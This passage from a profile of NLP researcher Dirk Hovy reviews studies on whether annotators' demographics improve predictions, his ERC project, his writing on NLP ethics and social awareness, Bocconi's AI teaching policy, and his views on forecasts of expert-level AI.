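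The probe often succeeded, but the results depended on the kind of text. With RoBERTa large, it reached an F1 of 80.68 for the gender of public figures from their Facebook posts, but only 57.32 for members of the US Congress, who write more formally. Models also picked up such knowledge slowly. Increasing the training text from one million to one billion words raised the average F1 by about five points, and a model trained on 30 billion words gained another 8.56. The 30-billion-word model came from a different series, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

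A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it represented authors' traits. The newer DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by almost seven points at recognising grammatical sentences but represented those traits no better. Training RoBERTa on other tasks, such as sentiment analysis, added no information about authors and sometimes erased some. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results do not establish that BERT was already adjusting to men and women in Hung's experiment. All the models were also tiny by today's standards.

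### Does a group predict a person's judgement?

Much of the later research concerns readers rather than authors. Whether a comment is offensive depends partly on who is reading it. If women and men judge comments differently, a program given the reader's gender should predict the reader's judgement better.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), which Hovy co-wrote, found that knowing annotators' demographic groups did not help a model predict their judgements. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The team used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by all annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As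 a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

For women's judgements, the basic model had an average F1 of 62.23, the model with real groups 62.25 and the one with random groups 62.41. For men's judgements, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63, in the same order. The models did not differ significantly for any group.

However, the basic model had already seen about twenty judgements by each person. Knowing that someone is a woman may not help after that, but may still help predict a stranger's judgements. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), again with Hovy, tested predictions for strangers directly. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 judgements by 2,614 annotators. They trained Meta's Llama 3 to predict each judgement from the text alone, from the text with the annotator's age, gender,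 race and education, or from the text with the annotator's ID number.

When the model had been trained on other judgements by the same annotators, their demographic profiles helped and their ID numbers helped much more. Neither made a noticeable difference for new annotators. A new annotator's number could not help because it was not in the training data, but the profile should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge.

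Orlikowski and his co-authors found that the model had instead learned to recognise individual annotators. The profile mainly improved predictions for annotators with a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator is a Black man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, just as a name would. Predictions for annotators with common profiles did not consistently improve.

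They acknowledge that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein had found the opposite in 2023, with demographic traits more useful than identification numbers. A study from October 2026 offers a partial explanation of such conflicts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, write a judgement as the sum of three parts:

y = c + δ + ε

Here c is how people in general see the text, δ is the shift that goes with the reader's demographic profile, and ε is everything particular to that reader. Demographic information can improve an estimate of δ but not of ε. For one person, ε is large enough to hide δ. Averaging over n people reduces the variance of ε from σ² to σ²/n, so with fifty readers it is a fiftieth as large, while δ remains.

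Their measurements fit this. In three datasets on offensive language, no single annotator trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. Giving trained models an annotator's profile left their accuracy in predicting individual judgements at about 58%. Profiles reduced the mean squared error in predicting the average judgement of all annotators from 0.120 to 0.095, and to 0.075 if the model first reasoned about how an annotator's background might matter.

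Some of that improvement may come from varying the prompts rather than from any knowledge about the groups. A model without profiles receives the same prompt for every annotator, so its yes-or-no answers vary little and their average tends to be near 0 or 1. With profiles, the prompts vary and the average becomes less extreme, even if the model knows nothing about the groups. Adding profiles hardly changed the share of texts the model classified correctly at this level. Still, the distinction is useful, since predicting how a population will react to a text, as a company might want to do, is a different task from filtering one user's feed on a website.

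### Who loses when a system ignores the speaker

The evidence that systems work worse for some groups is much stronger than the evidence that demographic information raises accuracy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists poorer performance for speakers of non-standard varieties in text classification, translation, question answering and conversation. It attributes this largely to training data that overrepresents native English speakers from rich Western countries. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) reports that most models did far worse on regional French expressions than on standard ones. Only proprietary models understood the regional dialect well, so its speakers have to pay and send their data to a company, or switch to the standard language.

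These studies extend Hovy and Søgaard's 2015 finding on age, but they concern dialect more than age or gender, and dialect is visible in the text. The obvious remedy is to train models on more dialect text, which does not require knowing who the user is.

Stating the user's group can even backfire. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 models with downloadable weights to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales, and compared the ratings with those of real groups. Without demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Instructing the models to answer as a member of a particular group moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

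One of their examples is a Reddit comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, asked to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", so its answers reflected little of the women's disagreement. This effect appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this stage of training is a cause.

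Bassignana and colleagues saw something similar in writing. When models adapted their style to a social class at all, they often produced a caricature. Hovy's examples from 2020 are dated, since a current chatbot can interpret "sick" as teenagers use it and explain nightfall to a five-year-old when asked, but imitating how a whole group writes or judges is harder.

None of these results calls into question the use of demographic information to evaluate a system. Hovy and Søgaard could discover the age gap only because Trustpilot users had stated their age. Developers who don't collect such information cannot tell which groups their system fails, even if the system itself never needs it.

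### What the project produced

INTEGRATOR's report for the period to August 2025, published by CORDIS, gives a total of 30 publications. That total is probably out of date, because the 30 titles listed on CORDIS are all from 2021 to 2023. Many of the papers deal with hate speech, pronouns or measures of bias such as HONEST. Only a few test whether demographic information improves a system.

The report is the project's own account, and its tone is very enthusiastic. It presents the paper by Hung and colleagues as a breakthrough without mentioning that the demographic gains largely disappeared under controls. Its summary leaves out the 2023 study of annotators. It states that an unpublished paper on the safety of language models influenced two industrial models, but names neither the paper nor the models.

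The report concedes that large language models made some of the planned work obsolete, including representation learning, one of the project's original goals. Hovy had intended to build better encodings of text for others to use in their systems, but companies now train general models on much of the internet, and developers rarely need a separate encoding for each task. The report says data labelled with authors' traits are still useful for testing and for social science. Bianchi, Hovy and Vincenzo Cutrona built Twitter-Demographer, a tool that adds demographic information to collections of tweets, but Twitter then cut off researchers' access to new data.

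INTEGRATOR is the only ERC grant on Hovy's Bocconi faculty page, which lists honours up to 2025. Bocconi University's *ERC Award Winners* also names Nozza, who won a grant for PERSONAE in the 2023 competition. According to CORDIS, she wants the project to let people adapt language technology to their own preferences and change it over time, for instance to control what they see on social media. She rejects the assumption that there is one right answer to whether a message is abusive.

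The studies by Orlikowski and his co-authors support this move from groups to individuals. Their model predicted people's judgements well only after it had been given other judgements by the same people. But a personal system would have to collect such examples from every user, which is a practical problem, and PERSONAE also comes with a promise to protect users' privacy.

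## His public position on AI and its social effects

In 2016 hardly anyone in NLP wrote about ethics. Hovy and Shannon Spruit, who worked on the ethics and philosophy of technology at Delft University of Technology, wrote a position paper, *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (2016), to start a discussion. They searched the ACL's online archive for words beginning with "ethic" and found three items: a panel discussion, a book review, and a paper mostly about the legal status and quality of datasets.

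Hovy and Spruit thought NLP had neglected ethics because of the kinds of text it studied. Medicine adopted rules for experiments after the Nuremberg trials revealed what Nazi doctors had done, and review boards now have to approve research on human subjects. NLP researchers mostly worked on newspaper articles and novels, so the boards took no interest. Social media changed this, because research on tweets can affect the living people who wrote them. Hovy and Spruit left privacy aside, as a problem for all the data sciences, and looked at harms that come from working with language.

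### The harms that Hovy and Spruit named

Exclusion comes from the data, because a program treats all language as if it resembled its training texts and so works worse for people who write differently. One of their examples was Hovy's tagger study, in which taggers worked better for older authors. They also suggested that standard language technology may be easier to use for white men from California than for women or people of Latino or Arab descent. The simplest remedy is to discard some of the over-represented group's texts until the groups are balanced, but this wastes data and requires developers to know who wrote each text.

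Overgeneralization comes from the model, especially one that always gives an answer. A program that guesses people's ages may congratulate a thirty-year-old on retiring, which does little harm. With different training labels, the same program could guess religion or sexual orientation and be wrong just as often. Hovy and Spruit proposed asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer. If so, the program should be able to abstain, for instance when its confidence falls below a threshold. They also briefly mentioned a related harm, bias confirmation, in which a system's mistakes can seem to confirm prejudices that people already hold.

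The choice of research topics can do harm too. People tend to think something is important if they can easily recall examples of it, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. If study after study reported that computers struggle with a certain group's language, readers might start to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal. Hovy and Spruit called this topic overexposure and admitted that it had no easy solution. The problem is awkward for Hovy because much of his research reports such gaps.

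Underexposure is easier to measure. Of the 31 most frequent languages in a random sample of tweets from 2013, 11 had no treebank, a collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure. Researchers try out new ideas on English because the tools for it already exist, and this reinforces the imbalance. Hovy and Spruit wondered whether the field would have relied so much on counting short sequences of words if English had as many word forms as Finnish.

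The last harm is dual use. Methods that identify the author of a historical text can also expose a political dissident, and programs that decode slang can help censors. Hovy had shown that techniques for detecting fake reviews can also be used to write them. He and Spruit thought that individual researchers could hardly deal with dual use and that the whole field would need to work together on it.

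Hovy and Spruit were also impatient with the public debate about AI, in which, they wrote, people either dismissed the whole approach or exaggerated its dangers. They attributed some of the alarm to overexposure. Overexposure may explain why people were worried, but it has no bearing on whether the worry was justified, and Hovy and Spruit did not discuss that.

### Workshops and ethics reviews

The linguist Emily Bender taught the paper in 2023. In her University of Washington slides, *Societal Impact of NLP*, she credits it with raising awareness in English-language NLP circles. She has worked with Hovy on ethics in NLP, so her assessment is not independent. She, Hovy and Spruit were among the six editors of the proceedings of the first ACL workshop on the subject, held in 2017, a year after the paper. A second workshop followed in 2018. In 2020 Bender, Hovy and Xanda Schofield gave a tutorial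 on teaching ethics in NLP courses.

Hovy later served on the ACL's conduct and ethics committees. His CV also lists the ethics advisory boards of two conferences in 2020, and he was a senior area chair for ethics at the ACL's annual meetings in 2020, 2021 and 2024. Ethics reviewers at these conferences examine papers whose data or possible uses ordinary reviewers have raised concerns about. This is the kind of collective check that he and Spruit had wanted for dual use, but it happens after researchers have already collected the data and built the system.

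### "Social awareness" as a common cause

*Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang et al., 2025), Hovy's second and more ambitious position paper, argues that many of the problems with bias, evaluation and risk in language models stem from a lack of social awareness. Hovy wrote it with Diyi Yang of Stanford University, David Jurgens of the University of Michigan and Barbara Plank, an old collaborator from Copenhagen who had moved to Munich.

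They call a system socially aware if it takes account of the social setting of language and of its own effects on that setting. One part of this is social factors, meaning who is speaking to whom, how they are related, what they want, and which norms and culture they share. Another part is interaction, which includes when to reply and when to keep quiet. The widest part, which they call implication, covers effects on society such as stereotypes, misinformation and lost jobs. They remark that social awareness is easiest to notice when it is missing. For example, a chatbot that tells a suicidal user to go ahead lacks social awareness, even though its reply is grammatical.

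They explain the gap historically. The founders of AI wanted machines that behaved like people, but researchers then split into subfields and chose problems they could solve, which in NLP meant grammar and information extraction. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as logic, is often easy for computers, and vice versa. Social life comes easily to people, so the paradox suggests it is hard for computers.

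Yang and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Train models on data from a much wider range of people, relationships and cultures, and on conversation, images and other material besides written text.
- Build models that can adjust in the course of a conversation and explain how they used social cues.
- Replace multiple-choice tests with interactive ones, including games in which a player has to work out what the others are thinking.
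- Compare models' behaviour with what psychologists and economists have found about people, for example about trust and attitudes to risk.

One idea in the first remedy goes beyond Hovy's ERC project. People use stereotypes as a rough first guess about a stranger and revise them as they get to know the person. Yang and colleagues call such guesses crude and potentially harmful, but they want models to work the same way, starting from categories and moving on to individuals. The later studies of annotators fit this idea well.

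"Social awareness" makes more sense as a name for a family of problems than as a testable claim about their common cause. A model may answer a child badly because it does not consider the child's age, but employers and governments are the ones who have to be aware of lost jobs, and a more tactful model would not help. The claim also does not fit easily with the four separate origins of bias that Shah, Schwartz and Hovy had described, since one of them, overamplification, is a side effect of statistical learning.

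Yang and colleagues add that social awareness does not commit anyone to a moral position, and they do not prescribe which perspectives a model should take. But they acknowledge that what helps one group may harm another. Developers therefore face the same choice as in SALMON about which behaviour to reward.

### Will larger models become socially aware anyway?

Yang and colleagues write that it is unclear whether language models would develop social abilities without explicit modelling. Larger models and more training have produced many abilities that nobody designed, and social awareness could be the next. But Yang and colleagues distrust the tests that seem to show social abilities in models. Psychologists can use questions to find out whether a person understands what other people believe, because the answers depend on how the person thinks. A language model, they argue, only generates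 likely words, so it can give the right answers without that understanding.

If this argument justified dismissing a model's human-like answers because they have a different cause, it would also justify dismissing the results of the experiments on trust and risk that Yang and colleagues recommend. Users need a chatbot to behave considerately in many situations, including unfamiliar ones. Better tests could establish whether it does, regardless of how it works internally.

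Recent evidence is mixed. Proprietary models handle regional French idioms well, which suggests that stronger general models do pick up some social knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' study, models also predicted average judgements better when they reasoned first, and reasoning is a general skill that developers improve for other purposes.

However, models have done poorly on implicit misogyny and on adapting to a writer's social class, though the next generation may do better. Two other findings are harder to set aside because further training itself caused the problem. Rewarding checkable answers made models worse at predicting annotators' disagreement, and Occhipinti and colleagues found the shift towards majority groups only in models trained to follow instructions. More training may well teach a model how different people talk and judge, but the usual kinds of training do not reliably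 teach it to use that knowledge.

Hovy prefers to deal with the problem of discriminatory text early. In Fabio Todesco's article *ChatGPT*, from the first months after the chatbot's release, he compared the filters meant to stop it from producing such text to "putting lipstick on a pig", because people could still get round them. His SALMON project applies the same reasoning to pre-training.

### AI in the university

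As dean, Hovy has also had to turn his opinions into policy. Bocconi's agreement with OpenAI covers all 17,000 students, professors and staff, and made Bocconi the first university in Italy to offer such access, according to Barbara Orlando's *Bocconi and OpenAI Join Forces to Transform AI in the Social Sciences*. In the same article, the rector, Francesco Billari, said the agreement would not have been possible without the advice of Hovy and of Vittorio Colao, a member of the university's executive committee. Access began on 30 June 2025 under a two-year contract, according to MediaLaws' *Training the Mind in the Age of Machines*. The university had also developed its own platform for generative AI experiments, LUIGI, which it describes in *AI @ Bocconi*.

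One plan is to build AI agents that simulate human behaviour so that social scientists can test theories on them. But there is evidence that models caricature social classes and understate disagreement within groups. Agents with these flaws would tend to confirm what researchers already expect, so the simulations need to be checked against real people.

Hovy (2026) published *AI turns the classroom from structured event into improv class* in Times Higher Education in April. A longer version is on Bocconi University's website. In both, he describes a colleague who asked, when the OpenAI agreement came in, what to do now that students had access to AI. Hovy replied that they had had it since November 2022. The ostrich approach is his name for the hope that it will all blow over.

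His main proposal for teaching is to replace much of the prepared lecture with workshops, in which the teacher sets out what students should learn and lets their questions guide the class. He writes that lectures made sense in the Middle Ages, when books were expensive. In a workshop, students might improve a prompt for an AI system, compare their solutions, and then check the output's sources, assumptions and bias. He admits that giving up control of the lesson is stressful at first, but says it has led to some of the most rewarding classes he has taught. Students still want professors in the room, and he points to the low completion rates of good online courses as evidence that few people learn well alone.

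Assessment has to change with teaching. Hovy wants students to justify their choices and verify evidence. He thinks oral exams are now better than multiple choice, although they are impractical for large classes. Bocconi lets teachers decide for each assignment whether students may use AI. It has also introduced AI courses for all new students and rewritten its code of conduct to explain what it expects of them.

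In the longer version, he goes further and would put AI literacy, critical thinking and the detection of bias ahead of the basics of a discipline, arguing that students now have easy access to foundational knowledge. This is the weakest part of his case, because checking AI output requires the knowledge he would postpone. A student who has not learned statistics, for example, cannot tell whether an AI system has chosen the wrong test, however critical the student's attitude.

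His optimism also rests more on judgement than evidence. He expects that most students will not use AI to avoid thinking, and notes that the calculator, the internet and Wikipedia did not destroy higher education. But he writes in the same essay that no earlier invention has affected education so thoroughly. That makes those precedents less reassuring, as does the fact that none of them could write a student's essay.

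### *Not Like Us* and the forecasts of expert-level AI

Hovy's next book for general readers is about another of his long-standing concerns, the habit of treating AI as if it were human. In Todesco's article he said that to a language model "words are just words", and that it produces sentences that are probable given its training data. In October 2024 he gave a talk at the Danish Pioneer Centre for AI (2024) on why language models do not understand language. The announcement of a later talk in Luxembourg, Purschke's *Artificial Illusion* (2025), says that thinking of a system as human-like helps people to understand and accept it, but also leads to exaggerated claims, overlooked problems and misplaced fears. Meanwhile, the models that sort email or recommend films go unnoticed.

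MIT Press has announced the book for 9 March 2027 under the title *Not Like Us*, with a subtitle that calls AI's difference from people a good thing. Only a description is available so far, and it presents the book as a field guide with practical questions, such as what models are good at, where they predictably fail, and who benefits from them. The description rejects both utopian and doom-laden forecasts and calls AI models instruments for specific problems, "not oracles that will reshape society or doom humanity".

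The publisher's description of the book is hard to reconcile with Hovy's essay, though such descriptions simplify. In the essay, Hovy writes that AI touches many aspects of life and work and will leave higher education looking "wildly different". He ends by saying that AI will not mean the end of humanity, but gives no argument or probability for this. The book will cover regulation in different parts of the world, but the description doesn't indicate which rules Hovy favours.

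Others expect AI to match human experts soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it to equal the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The results of 2026 have made such forecasts harder to dismiss. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Hovy's early description of language models does little to explain such a result.

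Progress on ordinary paid work has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Much of this is compatible with the idea that AI is unlike people. A machine can differ from a mathematician in every respect that interests Hovy and still prove the theorem, and Moravec's paradox suggests that machines will master logic before tact. The main disagreements are about social ability and consequences. Patel's forecast covers every field, including those where an expert has to understand a patient or a client, while Hovy and his co-authors doubt that models will acquire such understanding unless researchers deliberately work on it. A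 system that can do a large share of freelance projects to a professional standard could also change many people's working lives, even if "instrument" is the right word for it.
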